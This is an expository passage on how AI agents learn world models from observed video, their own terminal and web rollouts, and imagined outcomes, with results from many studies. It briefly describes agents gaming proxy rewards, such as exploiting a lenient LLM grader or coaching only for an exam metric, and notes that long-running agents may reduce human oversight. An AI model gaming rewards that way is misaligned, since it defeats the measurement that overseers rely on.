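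Block is a small example of the usual objection to passive data, that they lack the results of actions nobody took. Supporters of observation can rightly answer that, in millions of hours of video, an action one person avoids will often appear in someone else's footage. This variety doesn't help when everyone avoids the same action, or when people chose their actions for reasons the camera did not record.

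Prior knowledge can make up for a missing observation, as it did in most of the Block runs. But nothing in the demonstrations showed which runs had guessed wrong. A single push against the end of the row would have produced the missing observation, although the later runs show that a learner also has to draw the right conclusion from its data.

### Who did the interacting

All these systems needed some interaction data, and people supplied most of it.

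| System | Observed without actions | Interaction data | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1 million hours of video | Under 62 hours | People steering a robot arm |
| RoboJEPA | Video, through its frozen network | 6,692 hours | People steering robots, and robot policies |
| Dreamer 4, label test | About 2,440 hours of video | 100 hours | Paid players |
| Dreamer 4, diamond task | None | 2,541 hours | Paid players |
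| Pinductor | A language model's training text | 10 demonstrations and 3 episodes | The researchers, then the agent |

Only Pinductor's world model learned from anything the agent itself had done. The V-JEPA 2 robots took a picture after every movement, but used it only to plan the next movement. A learner can therefore acquire a useful world model without any experience of its own, as long as someone else has recorded actions it can take. In these cases, the contractors used the same keyboard and mouse controls as Dreamer 4, and the operators whose recordings trained V-JEPA 2 steered the same kind of arm it later controlled.

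## Language agents that learn from their own rollouts

A language agent working in a computer terminal can record its own experience in minutes, while people need a long time to record thousands of hours of their work. The agent types a command, the machine runs it, and the output shows what happened. Developers already collect many such rollouts to train agents by reinforcement learning. The standard method trains the agent to write commands but not to predict the terminal's output, so the rollouts' effect on its world model depends on how developers use them.

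### The argument for an era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will learn mainly by interacting with their environments, and that the resulting data will eventually far exceed the amount of human data used today. One can accept some of the argument's premises without accepting the others.

They first argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up or soon will use up most of the human data that could still improve a strong agent, and that progress from imitation is slowing. They give no figures for the slowdown. The claim that data is running out also fits text better than video, since the million hours used to train V-JEPA 2 are only a small sample of existing video.

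They also argue that more human data would not be enough, because an agent can't imitate a discovery that nobody has made, so the data must improve as the agent does. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. A proof checker can reliably check every attempt, but many environments don't provide such reliable feedback. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a web form that seems to go through, with no sign of whether each entry was right.

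Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from measured consequences instead of someone's opinion of a plan. An expert who judges a cake recipe without tasting the cake may reject a good idea, so the agent can't become much better than its judge. Someone who eats the cake can report how it tastes. For health, teaching and climate agents, they suggest rewards such as heart rate, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. But an agent can improve a number without achieving what it is meant to measure, for instance by coaching a pupil only for the exam. Silver and Sutton would let users' feedback adjust the reward over time, but they concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. This approach also relies on users noticing the problem.

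Today's language agents mostly work in short episodes and carry little over from one to the next. Silver and Sutton want each agent to learn from a continuous stream of experience that lasts months or years. But it is harder to tell which action caused a result in a long stream. Zhang and colleagues note that training on tasks with many steps is already inefficient and unstable when outcomes are delayed and ambiguous.

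In such a stream, the agent would talk to people and also act on the world directly, for example by running code or controlling laboratory equipment. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people would then have fewer opportunities to intervene. They think the slowness of physical experiments offers some protection, since a drug trial can't finish overnight, but that slowness also limits how much experience an agent can gather.

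Silver and Sutton's last premise is about reasoning. A model trained to think as people did 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and only contact with the real world could have corrected it. They expect agents to find better ways of thinking than human language, and they suggest a continually updated world model as one way to connect that thinking to reality. They admit that such agents may be harder to interpret. This argument also has a gap, because an agent can gather a lot of experience and get better at its tasks without getting better at predicting what its actions will do.

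### Which part of a rollout the agent learns from

Language models read and write text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an agent has to repair a program. It runs the program's tests, and the terminal prints an error about a missing module. The agent installs the module and runs the tests again, and they pass. The record contains text from several sources:

| Part of the rollout | Who or what wrote it | Use in standard training |
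|---|---|---|
| Instructions and task | The developers | The model reads it |
| Reasoning and commands (*action tokens*) | The model | The model learns to write more or less of it |
| Output of the commands (*observation tokens*) | The terminal | The model reads it |
| Result of the final check | A verifier | Reward |

The most common algorithm in these experiments is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model attempts a task several times, and an attempt with reward rᵢ gets the score

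Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, each success scores about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. Training makes the action tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all 16 fail, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from them, even though it has 16 records of what its commands did. Failure is common. In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) report that often fewer than 15% of a small model's rollouts solved the task.

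The terminal's output influences this training because the model reads it before writing the next command, but the reward doesn't require the model to predict that output. An agent that learns to run the tests before editing anything will succeed more often, whatever the tests print, because it can read what went wrong in the terminal. Prediction matters more when a mistake can't be undone, or when the agent has to compare several actions without trying them.

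These rollouts are unusually good data for a world model in one respect. The agent's commands depend only on the text it has read and on chance, so if the record keeps all of that text, no hidden fact like the coin in the button example can have influenced both the command and its result.

### Trying what the expert did not do

Zhang and colleagues developed a way to learn from outcomes without any reward. They call it *early experience*, and they released it in 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It starts from expert demonstrations:

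1. In each situation that the expert met, the model proposes several actions different from the expert's.
2. The environment carries out each one, and the researchers record what follows.
3. The model trains to predict these outcomes, along with the outcomes of the expert's own actions.
4. It then trains on the expert's actions in the usual way.

On a flight-booking site, the expert enters a valid date. One of the model's alternatives might be an impossible date, and the site responds with an error message. The loss in step 3 is

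L = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

which trains the policy's own network as a world model in text. The expert determines the situations and the learner chooses the actions. As with the drawer, trying several actions from the same starting point isolates the effect of each. But the alternatives go only one step off the expert's path, so the data don't show where a series of the agent's own mistakes would lead.

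In a second method, *self-reflection*, the model compares the two outcomes and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action. If the expert clicked on a $15 blue shirt and the model's alternative was a $30 red one, the model might explain that the red shirt exceeds the buyer's $20 budget.

The table shows the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. All figures are success rates except those for search questions, which are F1 scores.

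| Environment | Imitation only | Outcome prediction | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Function calls (BFCLv3) | 16.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Customer service (Tau-Bench) | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Search questions (SearchQA) | 41.0% | 44.3% | 41.8% |
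| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Using websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Both methods did better than imitation in every environment and with all three models in the main comparison. On WebShop, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat imitation trained on all of them.

Two control runs suggest that the outcomes themselves mattered. Success on WebShop fell to 25.0% when the model explained the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results. It reached 53.1% when the model used the same alternative actions only as examples of worse choices, without learning what followed them, but that training soon became unstable.

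The experiment doesn't cleanly compare the learner's own experience with the expert's, because the outcome-prediction stage included both and the imitation run predicted no outcomes. Adding alternatives per situation steadily improved outcome prediction's results, so the model's own actions probably contributed something. The method also has to return to each of the expert's situations to try the alternatives. This is easy in a simulator but may be impossible on a live website once the agent has placed an order.

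Human data remained useful even when rewards were available. Zhang and colleagues trained the models further with reinforcement learning in three environments. Models that had first gone through either method ended up ahead of those that had only imitated demonstrations beforehand. A model that started reinforcement learning without any demonstrations did worst.

### Learning to predict the terminal

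Shrivastava and colleagues, a group at Microsoft Research, published ECHO in May 2026. It trains the agent to predict the terminal's output while it learns to act, with the combined loss

L = L_GRPO + λ L_env

L_env = −(1/|O|) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the observation tokens O, and each term depends on the probability the model assigned to that token given everything before it. GRPO already processes the whole rollout, so the extra term requires no new rollouts and almost no extra computation. The model can now learn what its commands did even when a rollout fails.

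The weight λ has to be small. Shrivastava and colleagues used 0.05. At 0.1, the agent's performance stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, some agents ended up producing useless rollouts with predictable output, the opposite of what a curious agent looks for.

Small Qwen models trained on 8,770 terminal tasks were tested on TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public benchmark with 89 tasks. Each model attempted every task five times.

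| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.57% | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on expert demonstrations | 5.62% | 7.64% | 7.87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.27% | 5.17% | 10.79% |

ECHO roughly doubled GRPO's success rate for two of the models, but both methods rarely succeeded. Out of 445 attempts, successes rose from 12 with GRPO to 23 with ECHO for the 8B model, and from 23 to 48 for the 14B model. For the model that had seen expert demonstrations, they rose from 34 to 35. On 100 held-out tasks like those in training, where success was much more common, ECHO's advantage was between 5 and 10 percentage points for all three models.

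The researchers also measured how well the models predicted the outputs in 2,168 rollouts from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Every model predicted the same outputs, so their scores are comparable. GRPO barely changed the prediction error, although it had considerably improved task success. With ECHO, the 8B model's error per token fell from 0.29 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training. The average probability it gave the correct token (a geometric mean) therefore rose from about 75% to about 93%. On two less familiar sets of tasks, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.32 and from 0.35 to 0.25.

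So an agent's own rollouts can improve its predictions about another agent's actions, at least when it trains on the outcomes. But much terminal output is formulaic, so a model could improve on this measure by learning how a file listing looks without learning which command changes the files. Testing whether its predictions depend on the command would distinguish the two. The experiment also compares only training with and without predicting the output, so it can't show whether the agent would have learned as much from the output of someone else's commands.

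ECHO partly made up for a lack of expert demonstrations. The table's middle row includes about 15,000 demonstrations from another model, GLM-4.6. Without them, ECHO recovered only half of their benefit on TerminalBench-2.0, but 89% to 104% on the researchers' three other test sets. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the agent can learn for itself how a terminal responds, but that demonstrations still help with strategy, such as what to try first and when to stop.

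The researchers also switched off the reward and let an agent already trained with ECHO continue learning by prediction alone. Its success rate rose by 10.0 percentage points on a set of Python tasks and by 5.2 on one of two less familiar sets, but fell by 3.9 on the other. These figures use the best result reached during each run. For these three sets, the researchers kept only rollouts in which every command was valid, because otherwise the model could learn mostly about its own errors.

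### Whether the outcomes have to be right

In the household-task experiment by Che and colleagues, training on mismatched observations produced nine-tenths of the improvement in success, so ECHO's gains don't prove that its agents used what they had learned about the terminal. Lu, Lin and colleagues (*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, 2026) ran a similar check on their method, PaW, which also adds outcome prediction to reinforcement learning. They shuffled the data so that the observations followed the wrong actions.

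| Training (Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters) | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| With outcome prediction | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| With shuffled outcomes | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| With random tokens as outcomes | 69.8% | 60.8% |

Shuffling removed about 70% of the gain on ALFWorld and over 90% on WebShop, so most of the gain depended on correct outcomes. These results may differ from Che's because Lu and colleagues' agents were also learning from task rewards. The rewards may already have taught them general habits, such as avoiding loops, that Che's agents could pick up even from wrong observations.

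Outcome prediction can also help an agent that rarely succeeds. On WebShop, a small Llama model trained with GRPO reached only 4.0% because it seldom earned a reward to learn from, but it reached 62.2% with PaW.

### Text that is not worth predicting

Some of an environment's output is impossible to predict, such as a random product code on a shopping site. The usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token, has the largest gradients on such tokens. The gradient with respect to the correct token's logit has size 1 − p, which is 0.99 for a token in a random code with p = 0.01 and 0.85 for a token the model is starting to learn, with p = 0.15.

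Lu and colleagues instead used the loss 1 − p, which gives a push of p(1 − p), or about 0.01 for the random code and 0.13 for the learnable token. They ignored tokens that already had a probability above 0.2 and left out the quarter of steps where the model had been surest of its action. Bateman and colleagues' theorem suggests a reason for leaving out those steps, since a model can learn little about what actions do from an action that hardly varies.

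With the usual loss in its place, Lu and colleagues' agents scored 68.5% on ALFWorld and 57.2% on WebShop, worse than with GRPO alone. But part of the drop may have come from the weight on the prediction loss, which in their method is close to 1 when the agent mostly fails, about 20 times the weight in ECHO.

In *ENVRL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained gains with the usual loss by starting its weight at 0.2 or less and reducing it to zero during training. They also trained the agent to infer which action had led from one observation to the next. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate on ALFWorld was 77.4%, compared with 72.8% for GRPO alone. On WebShop, it was 67.0%, compared with 56.8% for GRPO alone and 62.8% when they kept the weight constant.

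Another approach rewards the model for getting the meaning of its prediction right. In RWML, the method from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), the model reasons about an action and then predicts the outcome in its own words. A separate network turns the prediction and the real observation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the model gets a reward if the two lists are close. RWML uses only the agent's own rollouts and no task reward.

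| Training | ALFWorld | Customer service (τ²-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Predicting the exact text | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task rewards only | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Exact text, then task rewards | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| RWML, then task rewards | 87.9% | 43.7% |

The two columns show results for different models. In τ²-Bench, another language model plays the customers. Training the first model to predict the exact text nearly eliminated its ability to do household tasks, though later training on task rewards restored it. A control run that rewarded only correct formatting reached just 15.1% on ALFWorld, further evidence that agents benefit from learning about real outcomes.

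RWML can fail too. On average, 43% of the first model's actions were invalid. RWML normally discards most examples that are too easy to predict. Without this step, success on ALFWorld fell to 2.9%. Success was also only 3.6% when a language model graded the predictions from 0 to 1, because the agent sometimes found answers that the grader wrongly scored highly.

Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, found that predicting whole observations can be worse than not predicting them at all. They trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, where a search returns many sentences but only a few are relevant to the question. Their method scores each sentence by how likely it makes the response the agent wrote next. The agent then learns to predict only the sentences that score well above average.

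| Model and questions | GRPO | With whole observations | With selected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, one step | 44.6% | 44.3% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, several steps | 18.9% | 17.7% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, one step | 45.9% | 48.8% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, several steps | 35.8% | 38.2% | 40.5% |

Predicting whole observations helped the larger model and slightly hurt the smaller one. The harm is less certain than it looks in the table, because most of the smaller model's drop on multi-step questions comes from a set of only 125 questions, of which it answered 19 correctly instead of 24. Another small model also did worse under two of four reinforcement-learning algorithms, again by about a point or less.

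If the agent's next response was mistaken, the selection will favour the sentences that supported the mistake. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence can agree with a response without being useful for the decision. Still, their results fit the finding in *Not All Errors Matter* that an agent can tolerate errors about things that don't affect its task.

### Runs that fell apart

The company Prime Intellect tested ECHO on other tasks, with mixed results, in *True Agents Model the World* (2026). One task was writing programs in Forth, a little-used language that the models knew poorly. With ECHO's usual weight of 0.05, a 106-billion-parameter model began to get worse at Forth after about 50 training steps. With a tenth of that weight, it did better on test problems than plain reinforcement learning for most of the run, but its performance dropped suddenly after about 500 steps. By then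 it had been through its 419 training problems nearly ten times, so it may have been memorising them. A 4-billion-parameter model tolerated much larger weights, and its training carried over to Forth problems harder than any it had practised on.

In a second set of experiments, agents answered questions by searching the web. Prime Intellect had expected search results to be poor training material because a model can hardly predict them unless it has memorised them. At first, predicting them improved scores on new questions. But after about one pass through the training questions, those scores collapsed while the training reward kept rising. The output of Forth code follows rules that apply to every program, and the smaller model showed no sign of overfitting after 38 passes of predicting only that output. When it also predicted pages of documentation, one run collapsed after about 600 steps.

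Prime Intellect describes these results as early, and some of the differences could be due to chance. It also advises against training on prediction alone, because agents trained that way got worse at their tasks. Shrivastava and colleagues' agents sometimes improved without a reward, but those agents had already trained with one.

### What the model forgets

Training on a new task can make a model lose knowledge it already had, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. *Retaining by Doing* (Howard Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that models forget less when they train on their own current outputs than when they train to copy text from elsewhere. The formula for the push suggests that this is because a model's own text consists mostly of tokens to which it already assigns high probability, and these push it only slightly. Text from elsewhere contains more low-probability tokens,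 each of which pushes the model hard.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* directly compares two versions of a model that learned from rollouts of the same agent on household tasks. One learned to reproduce the environment's text, while the other wrote its own predictions and was rewarded for accurate ones.

| Test | Before training | Predicting the exact text | RWML |
|---|---|---|---|
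| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 77.3% | 67.2% | 74.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 32.8% | 25.3% | 28.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 75.4% | 71.6% | 75.4% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 19.2% | 15.4% | 16.5% |

RWML preserved more on every test and changed fewer of the network's parameters. Real observations determined which predictions earned a reward, so this result doesn't show that a model can safely learn from its own unchecked writing. RWML's loss includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which could account for part of the difference. With the stronger model on the customer-service tasks, neither method lowered any score by more than 2.4 percentage points. The tests also don't measure variety, which reinforcement learning can reduce even when a model keeps its knowledge.

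Training on text from outside the model doesn't always cause forgetting. Prime Intellect measured how well its 4-billion-parameter model predicted 200 short extracts from Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning alone made almost no difference, but training on tool output improved the predictions, most of all when the tool was web search. Web pages resemble the text that language models first learn from, while the replies in ALFWorld are short and repetitive, which may be why learning to reproduce those replies did so much more damage.

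## Training on imagined outcomes

In most of the experiments with language agents, the outcomes came from a real program such as a terminal, a shop or a game. A world model can supply them instead, so the agent can practise without using the environment.

### Practice inside a learned model

Richard Sutton proposed the classic method, Dyna, in 1990. A Dyna agent repeats four steps:

1. It takes an action in the real environment and observes the next state and the reward.
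2. It uses this outcome to update its policy and its estimate of how much reward each state leads to.
3. It updates its world model with the same outcome.
4. It takes several imagined steps in the world model and uses them to update the policy and the estimates again.

The world model itself learns only in step 3, from real outcomes.

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested Dyna in a maze on a 6 × 9 grid, where the only reward came from reaching the goal. Without imagined steps, each trip taught the agent only one more move of the route, because the goal's value spread back one square at a time. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, the agent usually found the shortest route by its fourth trip. The imagined steps used only moves the agent could predict from its records, but they let it work out where those moves led.

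Repetition also strengthens mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong transition in the model can be used for many imagined updates, just as a real one can. In its example code, each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards its target, and ten imagined updates follow each real one. If all ten repeat the same transition and the target doesn't change, the estimate moves 69% of the way instead of 10%, whether or not the transition is right.

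An agent can't avoid this risk by imagining only familiar situations. *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces* (2018), a study using Atari games, found that imagined rollouts one step long bring little benefit, and argues that this would be true even with a highly accurate model. To get the most from its model, an agent has to imagine unfamiliar situations, where the model has had the fewest real outcomes to learn from and a policy can exploit its errors.

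Another of Sutton's experiments shows that agents can't discover a change in the world through imagination alone. Three agents learned a long route to the goal, and after 3,000 steps he opened a shortcut. Each agent took ten imagined steps for every real one, but their models still had a wall where the shortcut now was. The only agent that found the shortcut received a bonus for actions it had not tried in the maze itself for a long time, so it went back to test the wall. Because of the bonus, it earned slightly less than it could have while the maze stayed the same.

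### Why imagined data add no evidence

Let w be a possible set of rules for the world, D all the data that trained a model, and X anything the model then generates. Given D, the output X depends only on the training procedure and on random numbers, neither of which depends on w. Therefore

p(w | D, X) = p(w | D)

Someone who already has all the data that shaped a model learns nothing more about the world from the imagined outcomes it generates, however many there are. For a language model, that data means all its training text and any feedback from people.

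Treating imagined outcomes as new evidence can make an agent so confident in its estimate that real evidence barely changes it. Suppose a robot doesn't know how likely a straight pull is to open a drawer, and starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It pulls once, and the drawer stays shut. Its estimate is now 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.24. It then uses that estimate to imagine 1,000 more pulls, about 333 of which open the drawer. If it counts these as real, its estimate stays at 0.33 but the standard deviation falls to 0.015. After ten more real pulls fail, its estimate is still 0.33, whereas it would have fallen to 0.08 if the robot had ignored the imagined pulls.

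The equation limits the evidence available to an agent, but the agent can still become more skilled by training on imagined outcomes. Given enough computation, Sutton's agent could have calculated the shortest route from its records, and the imagined steps were one way to do that. A learner that never had D can also gain from X, much as a student learns from a textbook without repeating the experiments behind it.

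New evidence can enter in three ways. The most direct is a real outcome not in D, such as the result of another pull on the drawer.

A verifier's verdicts can also provide evidence. Suppose a language model writes programs and a test suite checks them. If a program has an even chance of passing, the verdict provides 1 bit of information. If only 5% of programs pass and nothing else distinguishes them, each verdict provides 0.29 bits on average. A verdict that the model could have predicted with certainty provides none. A model that grades its own output also adds no evidence, because the grades come from the same data as the output, though grading can still help it select its better answers.

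The remaining way is through another model that learned from different data, such as the language model that gave advice about the drawer. That model's advice is only as reliable as the real observations it learned from and its use of them. This doesn't work if both models were trained on the same data.

### Predictions as inputs, predictions as targets

"Training a model on its own predictions" can mean two different procedures. In one, the model receives its predictions as inputs but learns to predict what really happened. In the other, it learns to reproduce the predictions themselves.

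Suppose each of three tugs moves a drawer 10 cm, but a model predicts 8 cm per tug. If it starts from 0 and uses each predicted position to predict the next, it gives positions of 8, 16 and 24 cm. The table shows what the model learns from each procedure.

| Tug | Ordinary training | Predictions as inputs | Predictions as targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From 0, predict 10 | From 0, predict 10 | From 0, predict 8 |
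| 2 | From 10, predict 20 | From 8, predict 20 | From 8, predict 16 |
| 3 | From 20, predict 30 | From 16, predict 30 | From 16, predict 24 |

When the model's predictions are used as inputs, it first predicts 8 cm, but the recording shows 10, an error of 2 cm. It then receives 8 as input and predicts 16 instead of 20, an error of 4 cm. Finally, it receives 16 and predicts 24 instead of 30, an error of 6 cm. Correcting all three errors moves the model towards predicting longer movements. The procedure needs no new interaction because all the evidence comes from the recording.

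When the model's own predictions are the targets, the two always match, at 8 cm after the first tug, 16 cm after the second and 24 cm after the third. The error is always zero, so the model learns nothing. A second model trained on these targets would learn that a tug moves the drawer 8 cm. If the predictions involved chance, the model would also be learning from its own random draws, which can lead to model collapse over repeated rounds.

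Language models have taken predictions as inputs since at least 2015. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) noted that a caption-writing model trains on people's words but in use must continue from its own. Their method, *scheduled sampling*, randomly gives the model either the real previous word or its own before it predicts each word. The share of its own words grows during training, but the target is always the real next word. They tested the method on 5,000 images using BLEU-4, which measures how much a caption's word sequences overlap with those in captions written by people.

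| Previous word during training | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| Always the real one | 28.8 |
| The real one or the model's own | 30.6 |
| The real one or a random word | 29.2 |
| Always the model's own | 11.2 |

Random words produced about a fifth of the gain, so most of it came from practice with the model's own words. But always using the model's own words gave very poor results. One likely reason is that the next word in the human caption may no longer fit what the model has written. If the caption is "a dog runs" and the model has written "a brown", the next target is still "runs", which teaches it to write "a brown runs". *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) described scheduled sampling as treating a symptom rather than the cause.

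*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) analysed the same idea for agents, under the name *hallucinated replay*. Its example is a simple game in which a spaceship shoots at targets whose bullseyes slide from side to side. The model's only input is the current image, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving. It predicts everything else perfectly. But one misplaced bullseye creates an image unlike any in the training data, which makes the next prediction worse, and within a few steps whole targets disappear. A model trained to predict the real next image from its own flawed ones makes the same mistakes about bullseyes, but it keeps the targets in place, and hitting a target earns points even without a bullseye.

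Talvitie proved that in a deterministic environment, error measured this way gives a tighter bound on the harm to planning than one-step error does. The proof covers rollouts in which the actions don't depend on the state.

He also showed that the method can mislead when chance is involved. Suppose a coin is flipped once and then left alone. Even a perfect model may generate tails when the real coin landed heads. The model then correctly predicts that its tails will stay tails, but training counts this as an error because the recording shows heads. This mismatch occurs in half of all rollouts, so a model trained only on the steps after the flip would learn that tails turns into heads half the time.

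The drawer example has a milder version of this problem. The second lesson in the table is that a tug from 8 cm ends at 20 cm, but a drawer actually at 8 cm would stop at 18 cm. Talvitie's algorithm trains a separate model for each step of a rollout, so the model for the second tug learns only to correct the first model's output.

Developers of video models often use a simpler, related method. They add noise to the earlier frames and train the model to predict the real next frame from the noisy ones. The adversarial training that Agrawal and colleagues used with their planners also alters the inputs but keeps the recorded outcomes as targets.

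### A thousand simulated successes

A policy trained inside a world model learns from predicted outcomes, so it matters how much real data went into the predictions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared real and simulated data directly in *From Word to World*. They first trained language models to simulate text environments, using 40,000 real trajectories from ScienceWorld, a science-experiment environment, and 70,000 from WebShop. The resulting 7-billion-parameter simulator predicted the next observation and reward exactly 98.6% of the time in ScienceWorld and 79% in WebShop.

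One agent then collected 1,000 successful trajectories in each real environment and 1,000 in its simulator. New agents trained on the simulated trajectories did about as well as those trained on the real ones. In ScienceWorld, training on both sets worked better than training on either alone, though this doubled the data.

1,000 simulated trajectories could replace 1,000 real ones, but only after the simulator had learned from 40 or 70 times as many real trajectories. This saves real interaction if developers use the simulator to generate many more than 1,000 trajectories. Li and colleagues did not report how well an agent performs when trained directly on the successful runs among the original 40,000.

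The simulator also labeled which imagined trajectories had succeeded. In a separate test with text adventure games, GPT-4o mini won every game in the simulator, but the same actions won only 69% of the time when researchers replayed them in the real games. With GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, every simulated win was also a real one. A simulator trained on the play of a strong agent, GPT-4o, was apparently less reliable for a weak one, which does things that a strong agent avoids.

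A little real data in the right place can make a simulator much more useful. In WebShop, actions that GPT-4o chose in the simulator succeeded in the real shop only 56% as often as actions it chose in the real shop itself. When the simulated session started with real search results, the figure rose to nearly 100%. Search results depend on a large product catalogue, which the simulator could not have reproduced from its training data.

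The simulator also helped other models, because it had learned from shopping records that they might never have seen. When GPT-4 Turbo could simulate a purchase up to twice before making it, its success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose only from 61% to 62%. With up to 50 simulated purchases, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate fell back to 25.6%.

### DreamGym and the zero in its table

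Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, running reinforcement learning entirely inside a simulator. In their system, DreamGym, an 8-billion-parameter language model reasons about what an action would do, then writes the next observation and decides whether the agent has completed the task. It can look up similar past experiences, and it generates new variants of tasks that the agent solves only some of the time.

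The table gives success rates with GRPO, averaged over three small agents. The real steps in the headings are those the agents took during reinforcement learning.

| Environment | Real trajectories used to train the simulator | 80,000 real steps | Simulator only | Simulator, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 3,600 | 64.4% | 63.8% | 72.5% |
| ALFWorld | 5,200 | 72.0% | 66.5% | 74.4% |
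| WebArena-Lite | 4,800 | 6.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |

The simulators learned from real trajectories, although the paper lists the simulator-only agents as using 0 real data. A trajectory in these environments often has about ten steps, so the simulators learned from something like 36,000 to 52,000 real steps, roughly half as many as the agents in the third column took. DreamGym therefore considerably reduced the need for real data but did not eliminate it. In a test on WebShop, an agent still passed 50% when the simulator had learned from only 10,000 steps.

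The simulators also drew on other models. For every recorded step, a stronger language model explained why the action had led to that result, and the simulators trained on these explanations. Some of the trajectories for WebArena, a set of realistic websites, came from the best agents on a public leaderboard. Success on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 55.8% when the simulator did not reason before answering.

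Practice clearly helped agents use this knowledge. Agents that only imitated 20,000 real steps solved 33.3% of WebShop tasks, about half as many as agents that practised in the simulator. The comparison on WebArena-Lite is less informative because the researchers could run only four real sessions at a time and the website's checker graded some tasks incorrectly. The paper reports success rates above 30% on this benchmark in its text, but its results table lists 9–15% for DreamGym.

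Chen and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how much of an improvement made in the simulator will carry over to the real environment. The limit subtracts a penalty for changing the policy too much at once, and another for errors in the simulator:

2 [ ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)² ]

Here ε_R is the largest error in any predicted reward, ε_P is the largest error in any predicted distribution of next states, R_max is the largest reward for a step, and γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1, no error in predicted rewards and ε_P = 0.01, the penalty is 3.6. A successful attempt at one of these tasks earns at most 1, so the proof guarantees nothing unless ε_P is below about 0.3%, and the main evidence for DreamGym is its measured results.

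### Returning to the robot

DreamGym's main test trains the agent in the simulator without going back to the real environment. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, alternated between the two with a robot arm that stacked blocks, opened books, wiped a whiteboard, scooped snacks and drew circles. The robot began with a pretrained policy and 25 demonstrations per task. The researchers then carried out two rounds of the following steps:

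1. The robot attempts each task 50 times, and a person labels each attempt as a success or failure.
2. A pretrained video world model trains further on these recordings, alongside a large existing set of real robot data.
3. The policy makes 500 imagined attempts per task inside the world model, starting from real camera images.
4. A vision-language model picks out the imagined attempts that look successful.
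5. The policy trains on the real and imagined successes.

The policy trains on the imagined videos, but the world model learns only from real recordings. The two rounds included 500 real attempts and 5,000 imagined ones in total. The comparison policy had the same number of real attempts and trained only on the successful ones.

| Stage | Real successes only | Real and imagined successes |
|---|---|---|
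| Start | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| After 250 real attempts | 64.8% | 74.4% |
| After 500 real attempts | 75.2% | 86.8% |

With imagined successes, the robot did about as well after one round as the comparison policy did after two, so it needed roughly 250 fewer real attempts. Because the policy's actions vary, the researchers could run many imagined attempts from an image where the real robot had failed to pick up a scoop, then keep the successful ones.

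Training on imagined outcomes works only if the world model predicts failures accurately. The researchers tested the model on 50 recordings of the robot touching objects, 20 of which showed failures. After training on demonstrations alone, the model wrongly predicted success for 11 of the 20 failures. After training on the robot's own attempts as well, it did so for only one, but it wrongly predicted failure for four of the 30 successes, up from two.

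The vision-language model is a weaker safeguard. When it answered yes or no, it accepted 8 of 18 failures in a hand-labelled sample, so Guo and colleagues accepted only attempts that it rated at least 80% likely to be successful. Even a perfect judge of video could only determine whether an imagined arm had drawn a circle. Whether the real arm would have done the same depends on the world model's accuracy, which only the real attempts in the next round can test. Real successes were also useful for training the policy directly. On the drawing task, performance fell when the researchers left them out, and also when they halved the number of imagined attempts.

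## Model collapse and what prevents it

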